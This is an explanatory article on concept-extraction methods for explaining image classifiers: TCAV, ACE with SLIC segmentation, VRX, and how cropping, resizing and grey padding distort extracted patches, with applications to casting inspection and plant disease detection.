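# Patch Extraction, Autoencoders and Architectural Constraints as Ways to Extract Concepts from Image Classifiers

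## What a concept is and three ways to find one in an image classifier

Concept extraction is a family of techniques for explaining an image classifier, a model that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". The techniques find visual patterns that the classifier responds to, such as stripes, wheels or cracks, and estimate how much each pattern matters for a class. They belong to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to help people understand how machine-learning models work. Most explain convolutional neural networks (CNNs), image models whose layers slide small learned filters over the picture.

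Concept extraction is of practical interest largely because it can reveal when a classifier reaches the right answer for a bad reason. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues, 2023) considers factories that use CNNs to sort metal castings into sound and defective parts. A CNN might do this by detecting pinholes in the metal, or by relying on the photograph's background or the part's serial number. Its accuracy on the available images can look the same either way, so the problem may go unnoticed until a faulty brake disc passes inspection.

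### From pixels to class scores

*Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, from the notes for Stanford's computer vision course CS231n, uses the example of a 32×32 colour image, which is a 32×32×3 block of numbers with one sheet each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, each a small block of learned weights, say 5×5×3. The network places a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. It then moves the filter one pixel at a time, repeating the calculation at each position. The result is a sheet of numbers that records how strongly each position matches the filter's pattern. Twelve filters produce twelve sheets, which form a 32×32×12 block.

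CS231n calls each sheet an activation map. *ECLAD* (Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe, 2022), a paper on a concept extraction method of the same name, uses the term for the whole block, which suits the study of concepts better. In this sense, the activation map holds one vector of twelve numbers for each image location, and that vector is the network's description of what is there.

After the convolution, the network sets negative values to zero. A pooling step then shrinks the block to 16×16×12, and a final fully connected layer combines the remaining numbers into ten raw class scores, called logits, one for each category in the dataset. Real networks stack many such layers. According to CS231n, filters in the first layer learn to respond to edges of some orientation or blotches of colour, and filters in higher layers to whole honeycomb or wheel-like patterns. Because training sets the weights,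 nobody chooses these patterns, and it takes work to find out which ones a network has learned.

Each number in an activation map depends on only part of the image, its receptive field. (The course notes use the term more narrowly, for the size of a filter on the layer directly below.) *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a formula for its width in a network of $L$ layers. Layer $l$ has filters of width $k_l$ and a stride $s_l$, the number of positions the filter moves at each step:

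$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

A convolution of width 3 and stride 1, followed by pooling of width 2 and stride 2 and another convolution of width 3 and stride 1, has a receptive field of width 1 + 2 + 1 + (2×2) = 8, so one location in the last activation map covers 8 by 8 pixels. Each stride multiplies the contribution of later layers, and in a deep network the field can grow to cover most of the image. The formula gives only the field's outer limit. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* found that the influence of pixels inside the field has a Gaussian distribution, and that the "effective" field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one.

 

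A vector from a deep layer summarises a neighbourhood of pixels, so it cannot represent a single pixel, even if a picture of the vector seems to point sharply to one spot.

### Saliency maps and concepts

A saliency map explains one prediction by scoring the importance of every pixel in the image. The basic version scores the pixel at position $(a,b)$ by the derivative of the class logit $h_k(x)$ with respect to that pixel, $\partial h_k(x)/\partial x_{a,b}$. A large value means that a small change to the pixel would change the logit a lot.

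Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, object that such a map concerns a single picture, so a person who wants to know how the classifier treats a whole class has to look through many maps and generalise by eye. The reader also can't control which pattern a map highlights. In the paper's example, the ears are brighter in the map for one cat picture than in the map for another, but the reader can't work out from the two maps how much ears matter for the class "cat".

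Kim and colleagues also tested how well people read these maps. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, wrote a caption into each one, and trained four networks, each on a version of the dataset with a different share of wrong captions. A network could classify by the object, the caption or both, and its accuracy on pictures without captions gave an approximate ground truth for which it relied on. Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw saliency maps from two of the networks and rated how important the object and the caption were. The workers judged correctly which mattered more 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. This suggests that people can't reliably read saliency maps unaided. It is weaker evidence that concepts work better, because the workers rated only saliency maps. Kim and colleagues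 compared their concept scores with the ground truth directly, without human readers.

A concept is a visual pattern shared by many images that a classifier represents and may use. A saliency map of a scratched casting can show that certain pixels mattered, but not that they make up a scratch or that the classifier handles scratches alike from one casting to the next. *ECLAD*, by Posada-Moreno and colleagues, describes an extracted concept in practical terms as having a vector inside the network, an importance score and a set of example images that show people what the pattern is. The vector, called a concept vector, may be the centre of a cluster, one dimension of a learned projection, or a direction perpendicular to a dividing plane.

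What makes a concept a good one is harder to pin down. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced the extraction method ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation). They concede that a precise definition is not easy and ask for three properties instead:

- Meaningfulness: an example of the concept makes sense on its own, and different people attach similar meanings to it. A single pixel usually fails here, while a segment that shows a texture or part of an object passes.
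- Coherency: examples of the concept look like one another and unlike examples of other concepts.
- Importance: the concept's presence is necessary for the true prediction of samples in the class.

Meaningfulness and coherency depend on human perception, while importance depends on the classifier, so they may not coincide. A network may rely on a pattern that no one would recognise or could name, and a method that keeps only meaningful clusters will leave it out. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate importance with the object itself, which is necessary, and the background colour, which is not. This holds for a classifier that works as intended, but if a classifier has come to depend on the background, then the background is important in the sense that matters to an inspector. Omitting it would make an explanation less faithful, meaning less accurate about what the classifier actually computes.

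### Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

Kim and colleagues supplied the measure of importance that ACE and SPACE both use. They call it TCAV, for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors.

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score. She collects photographs of striped things, $P_C$, and random photographs, $N$, and runs both sets through the trained network up to some layer $l$. Let $f_l(x)$ be the activation map of image $x$ at that layer, flattened into a vector. She then trains a linear classifier to separate the vectors for striped images from the random ones with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector (CAV), $v_C^l$, is the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary, pointing toward the striped side. The photographs need not come from the network's training data, and the network itself does not change. In one of the paper's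 tests, thirty pictures per concept from an image search engine were enough to show that "arms" mattered more than other concepts for the class "dumbbell".

The sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $C$ for image $x$ is a directional derivative. Let $h_{l,k}$ be the part of the network that turns the activations of layer $l$ into the logit of class $k$. Then

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = v_C^l \cdot \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)$$

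The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ lists how fast the logit changes with each number in the activation. Its dot product with the CAV is the rate at which the class score rises when the activation moves a very small step along the CAV. A saliency map uses the same kind of derivative, taken with respect to a pixel. The TCAV score then gathers the sensitivities over all images $X_k$ of the class, as the share for which the sensitivity is positive:

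$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{1}{|X_k|} \sum_{x \in X_k} \mathbf{1}\left[S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\right]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for an image with positive sensitivity and 0 otherwise, and $|X_k|$ is the number of images in the class.

For example, in a toy layer with two numbers, if the gradient for one image is (0.2, −0.1) and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 0.2×0.6 − 0.1×0.8 = 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04. If three more images of the class have sensitivities of 0.30, −0.02 and 0.01, three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

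If the −0.02 were −2 instead, the average sensitivity would drop from about 0.08 to about −0.41. On average the concept would then push strongly against the class, but the TCAV score would still be 0.75. A concept with a sensitivity of 0.001 for all four images would have a negligible effect but a score of 1. This happens because the formula uses only the sign of each sensitivity, as Kim and colleagues note, adding that a different metric could account for magnitude. Ranking concepts by TCAV score therefore shows how consistently each one favors the class, though it is easy to misread as a ranking by strength. The score also doesn't establish the necessity that Ghorbani and colleagues ask for under "importance", since a derivative describes the effect of a tiny step, not of removing the concept from the image.

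Any set of images yields a CAV, even if the images have nothing in common. A flattened 16×16×12 layer has 3,072 numbers, and in a space that size a boundary separating sixty images will almost always exist. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, against different random images, and keep the concept only if a two-sided t-test shows that the resulting scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test rejected a spurious finding that "dotted" was important for zebras at one layer of GoogLeNet, a widely used CNN. With that many runs, though, even a small departure from 0.5 can pass, so a concept that passes has a consistent effect but not necessarily a strong one.

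The captioned pictures also provided a check on the TCAV score. For cabs, all four networks relied on the object more than the caption, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, the score for the object rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did accuracy on pictures without captions. This is a modest validation, with three classes and four networks, but it is one of the few cases where something close to the right answer was known in advance.

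A CAV also captures whatever else its example images share. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because CEOs often wear pinstriped suits. When two concepts regularly occur together, the score can credit the wrong one, a problem known as confounding.

The same paper tested TCAV on a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the TCAV score was rather high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade, and the network often graded mild cases as moderate. A doctor consulted for the study said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight for grade 1. This is weak evidence, from one expert and one model, but her remark covered a whole class of patients in her own vocabulary, and saliency maps would probably not have led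 her to it.

### Three working principles

TCAV tests concepts that somebody has already thought of. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the number of possible concepts may be unlimited and that people may fail to choose the right ones to test. Concept extraction tries to remove this dependence on human choice. The analyst supplies a trained classifier and a set of images, and the method returns the concepts and their scores.

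In the SPACE paper, Posada-Moreno and colleagues group concept extraction methods by three principles. The first is patch extraction, which means cutting regions out of the input images, clustering them and testing the clusters. They place ACE, ConceptSHAP and VRX in this group; VRX uses gradients to guide the discovery of patches. The second is to use an autoencoder, a network trained to compress or recode its input and then reconstruct it. Their examples are CaCE (Causal Concept Effect) and work by Utkin and colleagues on variational autoencoders. The third is to change the classifier's architecture to constrain certain layers. This group includes concept bottleneck models, which pass the whole prediction through a layer of named concepts, and concept whitening, which realigns a layer so that its axes correspond to chosen concepts.

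A concept can start out as a piece of an image, an element of a learned code, or an entry on a list that someone builds into the network. This division is helpful as a sketch of mechanisms, but the first problem is that Posada-Moreno and colleagues label all three "post-hoc".

They define post-hoc methods as ones that analyse trained models without having to modify the architecture. Changing the architecture is hard to fit under that definition, and the same passage calls ProtoPNet, a network that classifies by comparing image regions with learned prototypes, ante-hoc because of its special architecture. A bottleneck model would seem to be ante-hoc for the same reason. In *ECLAD*, Posada-Moreno and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, do describe custom architectures that constrain what a CNN represents as ante-hoc, and they keep "post-hoc" for methods that analyse an existing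 network.

Whether concept whitening is post-hoc is more debatable. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), describes it as a modification of a hidden layer in a network that has already gone through ordinary training. If "post-hoc" only means "after training", whitening qualifies, and *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) counts it among the post-hoc works. The stricter sense, in which the classifier must also remain unchanged, seems more useful, because altering a layer produces a new classifier, and an explanation of the new classifier may not hold for the old one.

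Poeta and colleagues observe that post-hoc methods are the only option when a model already exists and cannot be changed, and that they do not reduce its accuracy. However, these methods do not guarantee that the model uses the concepts in the explanation. The survey cites a comparison on a dataset of bird photographs, in which linear classifiers on an ordinary network's activations identified the birds' attributes with 91% accuracy, compared with 97% for a network trained to predict them. Ordinary networks evidently carry much of this information, but being able to read an attribute off a network does not show that the network's prediction depends on it.

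CaCE also fits the grouping badly because it does not extract concepts. It estimates how a classifier's output changes when a concept is present or absent, using an autoencoder to generate the images for that comparison. As with TCAV, someone has to specify the concept first, though the two methods measure its effect differently. An analyst looking for an unsuspected bias would need another method to propose candidate concepts.

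ConceptSHAP, meanwhile, sits oddly among the patch methods. In *ECLAD*, Posada-Moreno and colleagues contrast it with ACE on just this point: ACE segments images and clusters the encoded pieces, whereas ConceptSHAP learns a lower-dimensional projection of the network's activations and treats each dimension as a concept. That places it nearer to the autoencoders trained on activations. (Strictly, ConceptSHAP is the name of the importance score in that work, but many papers use it for the whole method.)

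Published surveys group these methods differently. Gupta and Narayanan group them by how they represent a concept, and their category of vector-based representations includes CaCE, ConceptSHAP and concept whitening, one from each of the three principles in the SPACE paper. Poeta and colleagues first ask whether the user can modify the model, then whether annotated concepts are available. The table shows their classifications beside the SPACE grouping.

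| Method | Principle according to Posada-Moreno and colleagues in SPACE | Leaves the classifier unchanged | Finds its own concepts | Category in Poeta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | None (a test for given concepts) | Yes | No | Post-hoc, supervised |
| ACE | Patch extraction | Yes | Yes | Post-hoc, unsupervised |
| ConceptSHAP | Patch extraction | Yes | Yes | Post-hoc, unsupervised |
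| CaCE | Autoencoder | Yes | No | Post-hoc, supervised |
| Concept bottleneck models | Changed architecture | No | No | Explainable by design, supervised |
| Concept whitening | Changed architecture | No | No | Explainable by design, supervised |

The survey's two questions are probably the better place to start when choosing a method, because the answers rule out whole categories at once. But they give little information about how a method finds its concepts. The survey puts ACE and ConceptSHAP in the same category, although ACE clusters image segments and ConceptSHAP learns a projection. The methods tend to go wrong in how they handle these segments and projections.

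## Patch extraction: segmenting images and clustering the pieces

ACE explains one class at a time. Given a trained classifier and pictures from one class, such as police vans, it cuts the pictures into pieces, groups the pieces that produce similar activations in the network, and gives each group a TCAV score. For police vans, the groups include wheels, "Police" lettering and patches of asphalt. Ghorbani and colleagues tested it on Inception-V3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They picked 100 of the classes at random and took 50 training images from each.

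### Cutting up the pictures

The pieces are superpixels, irregular regions of neighbouring pixels with similar colour. Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2011), in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*, proposed the algorithm that ACE uses to make them, SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering). To divide an image of $N$ pixels into about $k$ superpixels, SLIC places $k$ centres on a regular grid with spacing $S = \sqrt{N/k}$ and shifts each one slightly so that it does not start on an edge. Every pixel joins the nearest centre, every centre moves to the average colour and position of its pixels, and the two steps repeat about ten times. "Nearest" combines colour and position:

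$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2}$$

Here $d_c$ is the difference in colour between the pixel and the centre, $d_s$ is the distance between them in the image, and $m$ sets the compactness. At the default $m = 10$, a distance of one grid interval counts as much as a colour difference of 10 units. A smaller $m$ gives ragged superpixels that follow edges closely, and a larger $m$ gives more compact ones.

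ACE runs SLIC three times on every image, with the number of segments set to 15, 50 and 80. In an image of 300 by 300 pixels, SLIC's grid spacing would be about 77, 42 and 34 pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues chose the three levels to capture whole objects, parts of objects and textures.

A person could cut out meaningful regions better than SLIC, and so could a semantic segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a category such as "road" or "wheel". Ghorbani and colleagues decided against such networks because they need more computation and mostly work at a single resolution. They accept that some SLIC segments will be meaningless or will mix several things. SLIC uses no information about objects or the classifier, so one segment may well contain half a wheel and some road.

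This step assumes that whatever the classifier relies on will appear as a connected region of fairly uniform colour, at one of three sizes. Many textures and parts do, but the distance between two holes in a metal part does not, nor does the overall outline of an object against a cluttered scene. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE covers only concepts that take the form of groups of pixels.

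### From segments to concepts

Because the classifier accepts only images of a fixed size, ACE pads each segment with grey (a value of 117.5, which Inception-V3 treats as zero) and enlarges it to the full input size, ignoring its original proportions. This assumes that the network responds to an enlarged, stretched wheel on a grey background much as it would to the wheel in a photograph. Researchers have since proposed several fixes for the resulting errors. Ghorbani and colleagues found that resizing "works fine in practice", though they expect it to work best with classifiers that tolerate changes of scale and proportion. Losing the original size is useful for some purposes. For example, ACE put two car windows into the same concept although one was twice as big as the other.

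ACE then runs every enlarged segment through Inception-V3 and records the activations at a late layer, "mixed_8". Earlier layers are better at matching textures and colours and later ones at matching objects, and mixed_8 gave the best compromise. ACE measures the similarity of two segments by the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between their activations.

The rest of the method depends on that distance tracking visual similarity. Ghorbani and colleagues present the network as a substitute for a person who would sort the segments by eye, and they cite *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) as evidence. In that study, people saw a 64-by-64-pixel patch and two distorted copies, for example one blurred and one noisy, and chose the copy closer to the original. Distances between the activations of trained networks matched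 people's choices much better than older formulas for image similarity did. Untrained networks did far worse, so the match depends on training and not just on architecture.

These results are good evidence about distortions, and they make ACE's assumption plausible, but they don't test it. ACE has to determine whether a wheel from one van belongs with a wheel from another, seen from a different angle and in different light. Zhang and colleagues used small patches to keep high-level meaning out of people's judgements. They also point out that similarity has several senses, since a red circle resembles a red square in colour and a blue circle in shape.

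A more accurate classifier is not necessarily better at matching human judgments of image similarity. Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, scored 722 networks on their agreement with people. Agreement rose as accuracy increased to a modest level, then fell as accuracy increased further. ResNet-18, with an accuracy of 52.0% on small ImageNet images, scored 68.5 for agreement, while the more accurate EfficientNet-B5 (66.3%) scored 67.2. This 1.3-point difference is small, but the usable range is only 9.6 points, from 64.3 for an untrained network to a maximum of 73.9, which is limited by disagreement among the human raters.

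The network also stands in for a person in judging which segments are alike, and the two can disagree. If the network treats two segments as alike and a person would not, an explanation of the network should arguably group them, but a readable one should separate them. Ghorbani and colleagues mention this disagreement as one possible reason that ACE sometimes returns incoherent clusters. Segmentation and clustering errors are other possible reasons, and users cannot tell from the output which has occurred.

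ACE forms the clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves the centres and repeats. SLIC adapts the same general procedure for pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues also tried two other clustering algorithms, and they set the number of clusters to 25. They kept only the 40 segments closest to each cluster's centre, reasoning that a distant segment is either meaningless or belongs to a concept too rare to form its own cluster. The 25 clusters therefore keep at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments per class. ACE discards the other 86% or more, and the user sees only the most coherent of the segments it keeps.

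A cluster then has to be common enough in the class. It survives if any of these holds:

- its segments come from more than half of the 50 images;
- they come from more than a quarter of the images, and the cluster has more than 50 members;
- the cluster has more than 100 members, however few images they come from.

(The sizes presumably refer to clusters before trimming, since a cluster of 40 could never meet the last two conditions.) This filter is meant to remove accidental patterns, such as grass that fills many segments of a single police van picture. It would also remove a rare cue that the classifier does use. If three castings out of fifty carried an inspector's chalk mark that the classifier had learned to use, ACE would probably not report it.

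Finally, ACE treats the segments in each cluster as examples of a concept, trains CAVs to separate them from random images, and ranks the clusters by TCAV score. Ghorbani and colleagues say any other importance score could replace TCAV.

### What it costs

Three levels of segmentation give up to 15 + 50 + 80 = 145 segments per image, and each needs its own forward pass through the network. The 50 images for one class therefore take up to 7,250 passes, compared with 50 for the images themselves. Explaining 100 classes takes up to 725,000 passes, and explaining all 1,000 ImageNet classes takes up to 7.25 million. SLIC adds little time. Achanta and colleagues timed it at 0.36 seconds for a 320 by 240 pixel image on a dual-core computer of the time, so the 150 runs for one class would take about a minute. ACE needs little computation to explain a single class, such as "defective", but a considerable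 amount to explain a thousand.

At 25 clusters per class, ACE could also yield up to 25,000 concepts on ImageNet before filtering. Because it handles each class separately, it doesn't link a concept in one class to the same concept in another. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), an interactive tool for non-experts built on ACE, clusters the concepts again across classes. In one example, the classes "white wolf" and "Samoyed" share a concept of white fur, which may help explain why a network confuses them.

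### What people made of the clusters

Ghorbani and colleagues tested in 2019 whether ACE's concepts were coherent and meaningful to people. They measured coherence with an intruder test, in which thirty participants saw six images at a time and picked the one that differed conceptually from the rest. Fifteen questions used concepts from ACE and fifteen used concepts that people had labelled by hand in an existing dataset. Participants answered 99% of the ACE questions and 97% of the others correctly. Guessing would give about 17%.

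The segments in an ACE cluster clearly look alike. The two-point lead over the hand-labelled concepts means little, since both scores are close to the maximum and the trimming described above gave the ACE segments an advantage. The test also does not show whether the classifier uses the concepts, because neither the questions nor the answers involve a prediction. For example, asphalt appears in nearly every picture of a police van and forms a coherent cluster that would pass an intruder test, yet ACE scored it as unimportant for the class.

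In a second experiment, 30 participants compared four segments from the same concept with four random segments from the same class and chose the more meaningful set. They chose the concept 95.6% of the time. They then described it in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words covered 77% of the descriptions. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". They seem to have recognised the same thing but disagreed about how much of it the concept covered. This can matter in practice, because an engineer who reads a cluster as "person" might look for a different fault in the data from one who reads it as "face".

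### Whether the classifier needs the concepts

To check the concepts' importance, Ghorbani and colleagues measured how they affected the classifier's predictions. They segmented 1,000 validation images from the same 100 classes and assigned each segment to the concept it most resembled. They then either built images up by adding concepts, starting with the most important, or removed concepts from images in the same order. Adding the top five brought accuracy "within 80%" of its original level, which presumably means to about four-fifths of it. Removing those five caused the network to misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously got right.

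This is better evidence of importance than the human studies can offer, but a network may fail on an image with concepts removed only because it was not trained on images like it. One segment at the coarsest level covers about a fifteenth of the picture, so removing five concepts could easily blank out a third of it or more. Ghorbani and colleagues also added and removed concepts in random and in reverse order for comparison, which helps but does not rule out this explanation if the important concepts tend to cover more of the image. *FACE* (2025) reports that on similar insertion and deletion tests with another network, ResNet-34, ACE's concepts did substantially worse than those of methods that factorise activations.

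Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether the network could recognize a class from its concepts without their usual arrangement. They made 100 images per class by scattering example segments of the class's four most important concepts at random on a blank background. The network classified more than 80% of these images correctly for 20 of the classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes.

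For classes such as zebra, king snake and lionfish, the right textures and parts are often enough for Inception-V3 to recognize the class, wherever they appear in the image. Ghorbani and colleagues connect this with other research showing that CNNs trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture. The result varies a lot between classes, though, and it doesn't show that the network needs these textures and parts. Scattered pieces of zebra skin may be classified as a zebra because nothing else in the image suggests another class, and the network might weigh the same skin differently in a photograph that also contains a horse.

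In the best-known finding, the most important concept for the basketball class was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training images they checked, so training strongly favoured learning the association. A TCAV score measures how consistently a concept favours the class, not how strongly, so the ranking alone does not show that jerseys count for more than the ball. But the stitched images add some independent evidence that jerseys matter, because scattered pieces of jersey were enough to make the network classify an image as basketball. Such a network would presumably risk mistaking other sports played in jerseys for basketball, or missing a ball on an empty court.

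ACE also returned some concepts that look like duplicates. Three showed wavy, calm and shiny sea, all with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents the three differently or ACE split one concept into three. They report that incoherent concepts never reached the top five in any of the 100 classes, which is reassuring for readers who look only at the highest-scoring concepts.

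### An application: diseased leaves

In *Explainability of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Classifiers Through Automated Concept Identification*, Amara, König-Ries and Samuel (2024) applied ACE to a plant disease classifier. They fine-tuned an Inception-V3 network, pretrained on ImageNet, on PlantVillage, a public set of 54,323 leaf photographs. Each of its 38 classes is either a crop with a particular disease or a healthy crop. The network reached 95% accuracy on the test images.

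Many of the concepts ACE found would make sense to a plant pathologist. For black rot, segments with disease spots scored much higher than unaffected parts of the leaf. For healthy leaves, the top concepts showed vein patterns, which experts also use to identify species.

Other concepts were worrying. Some high-scoring ones consisted of background, which differed between classes, with light purple behind apple leaves with scab and darker grey-brown behind tomato leaves with spider mites. Leaf shadows also appeared as concepts, and dark shadows may be easy to confuse with dark lesions. The top concepts came mostly from the background in the classes the network recognised least well, such as tomato early blight, where it found only 59% of the diseased leaves.

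Amara and colleagues conclude that the network had learned the background instead of the disease in these classes. That is plausible, and the 95% accuracy is not evidence against it, because the test images came from the same collection and so presumably had the same backgrounds. But the researchers did not change the backgrounds to see whether the predictions changed. Plain backdrops also make very uniform segments, which are easy to cluster, so some background concepts would probably turn up whatever the network relied on. Photographing a few scabby apple leaves on grey-brown card would be an easy test. ACE made it possible to notice this possible problem without anyone having to think of "purple background" beforehand.

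### VRX: gradients and relations between concepts

Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks*, treat background concepts mostly as noise, although these were the most useful discovery in the plant study. When they ran ACE on 50 images of ambulances, the concepts fell largely on the background, which they attributed to the small number of images. (Ghorbani and colleagues had found 50 images sufficient for their classes.) Their method, VRX (visual reasoning explanation), first filters each image with Grad-CAM, a type of saliency map that uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to mark regions relevant to a class. VRX blanks out everything below a threshold and extracts concepts from the rest in the same way as ACE. In the ambulance example, the new concepts focused more clearly on the vehicle.

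Unlike ACE, VRX uses the classifier before segmenting the image. SLIC still draws the boundaries, but only within the regions that Grad-CAM selects using the classifier's gradients. If Grad-CAM is accurate, a background that the network relies on should pass this filter. Otherwise, VRX could hide the kind of bias that an inspector is looking for. The cleaner concepts in the ambulance example would look the same in either case.

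VRX's larger addition is a model of how concepts relate to one another. ACE outputs a list of concepts and does not use their order or position. VRX represents an image as a graph whose nodes are concepts, with connections in both directions between every pair. It builds the graph by segmenting the image, computing the activations of each patch and matching them with the average vector of each concept. Each connection holds the positions of the two concepts and a learned weight for how much one depends on the other. VRX builds a separate graph of the same image for every class under consideration, so it also represents a fire engine, though poorly, with the concepts for ambulance and school bus.

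A graph neural network, which is a network that passes information along such connections, then processes the graphs. In its basic form, each layer replaces the vector $u_i$ of concept $i$ with a new one:

$$u_i^{\text{new}} = A\,u_i + \sum_{j \neq i} w_{j \to i}^{(c)}\, B\,u_j$$

The new vector is a transformed copy of the old one plus a weighted sum of the other concepts' vectors. All classes share the learned matrices $A$ and $B$, and $w_{j \to i}^{(c)}$ weights the influence of concept $j$ on concept $i$ in class $c$. The full version also feeds in the positions. A final network combines the graphs into class scores, and training pushes these towards the original classifier's scores for the same image. VRX can then use gradients in the graph network to assign a positive or negative contribution to every concept and relation.

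Ge and colleagues tested this on 119 images that Xception, another CNN, had misclassified. In one, Xception classified a fire engine as an ambulance, and VRX attributed the error to the wheel region. Pasting in a good wheel from another fire engine corrected the prediction. Edits guided by VRX corrected all but 5 of the images. Pasting in random patches instead left 117 wrong, and replacing concepts that were already good with other good ones left 115 wrong.

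The controls make it fairly clear that VRX located the regions where the evidence for the right class was weak. It is less clear that VRX explained the errors, because pasting in strong evidence for a class may correct a prediction whatever caused the mistake. The test also provides little evidence about relations, although VRX attributed 108 of the 119 errors to a mixture of faulty concepts and faulty structure.

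Two other experiments address relations more directly. When Ge and colleagues moved a fire engine's wheels into the sky, the contributions that VRX assigned to the wheels' relations with other parts fell. They also trained a ResNet-18 network on toy buses, military vehicles and tanks, each photographed in a single pose, and tested it on all three poses. Accuracy was 50%. In VRX's explanations of most of the errors, the parts matched the correct class but their arrangement did not. Adding 450 pictures of the military vehicle in all three poses raised accuracy to 60%, whereas adding 450 in the original pose made no difference. The diagnosis was correct, but the researchers had introduced the bias themselves, and a wider range of poses would be an obvious remedy even without VRX.

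These results are in tension with those from the stitched images, where many classes were still recognized after their parts were arranged randomly. The two are compatible, since the networks and classes differ and the stitched images failed for many classes. Still, the tension makes it unsafe to assume that a relation matters to a classifier just because VRX assigns it a contribution. The contributions come from the graph network, which is trained only to match the classifier's outputs and could do so using positions that the classifier ignores.

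*Schema Inference for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) raises the related objection that the graph network has to memorise the graphs of all the classes, which makes VRX as a whole harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues ruled out VRX for their interactive tool because of the resources needed to train a graph for every class.

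## How cropping and resizing distort patches, and the proposed repairs

ACE records how the classifier responds to enlarged cut-outs on grey, not to wheels as they appear in photographs. These responses determine which segments are clustered together and what each cluster's CAV is. If the cut-outs are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning images unlike the classifier's training data, both the clusters and the CAVs may reflect the network's reaction to the alteration. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, consider this likely for a network trained on complex images. They add that ACE explains regions of the image instead of concepts inside the network, because SLIC segments the image without using the network.

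### What changes when ACE cuts out a patch

Suppose a classifier takes images 224 pixels wide, and a photograph of a casting shows a hole 7 pixels wide. ACE cuts out a 28-pixel patch around the hole and enlarges it eight times in each direction, so the hole becomes 56 pixels wide while the network's filters stay the same size. A location with a 40-pixel receptive field could take in the whole of the original hole, including its rim and some metal. In the enlarged patch, that field could lie almost entirely inside the dark hole. Interpolation, which fills in new pixels between the old ones, also blurs the rim, so a change from bright to dark that took one pixel now takes about eight. If the segment is not square, stretching distorts its shape too. For example, a round hole in a segment 20 pixels wide and 60 tall becomes an ellipse three times as wide as it is tall.

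Another way to fill the input is to lay 64 copies of the patch in an eight-by-eight grid, which keeps each hole 7 pixels wide.

The effect of enlarging a patch depends on the classifier. People photograph vans from many distances, so a network trained on such pictures has to recognize wheels of many sizes. A camera above a production line stays in one place, and the size of a hole may be all that separates a normal feature from a defect. Ghorbani and colleagues caution that their similarity measure "works the best with classifiers robust to scale and aspect ratio". This matters most for inspection networks, which often lack that robustness because their training doesn't require it.

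The grey padding causes a different problem. A round segment fills about 79% of its bounding box, which leaves about a fifth of the enlarged picture grey, and a thin diagonal segment leaves far more. The grey is meant to show that nothing is there, but a CNN cannot skip pixels. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares in ImageNet photographs and ran the results through ResNet-50, a CNN. Its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was black, the predictions had little to do with its content. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias. Vision transformers process an image as a set of separate squares and can leave some out, and the one in this study kept predicting related classes.

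Scattered black squares look like a crossword, so this result probably overstates the harm done by a grey surround. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that ResNet-50 performed better when they blanked out the most important squares first, which tend to lie together, than when they chose squares at random. They also found that the outline of a blank area carries information, a problem closer to ACE's situation. Covering the main object in each photograph with grey or black reduced accuracy on classes with a distinctive outline, such as sunglasses and obelisks, much less than a method designed to hide the outline as well. ACE's grey surround traces the outline of each segment just as sharply. Posada-Moreno and colleagues suspect that ACE's rescaling makes this worse, so that segments end up in the same cluster because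 of their shape.

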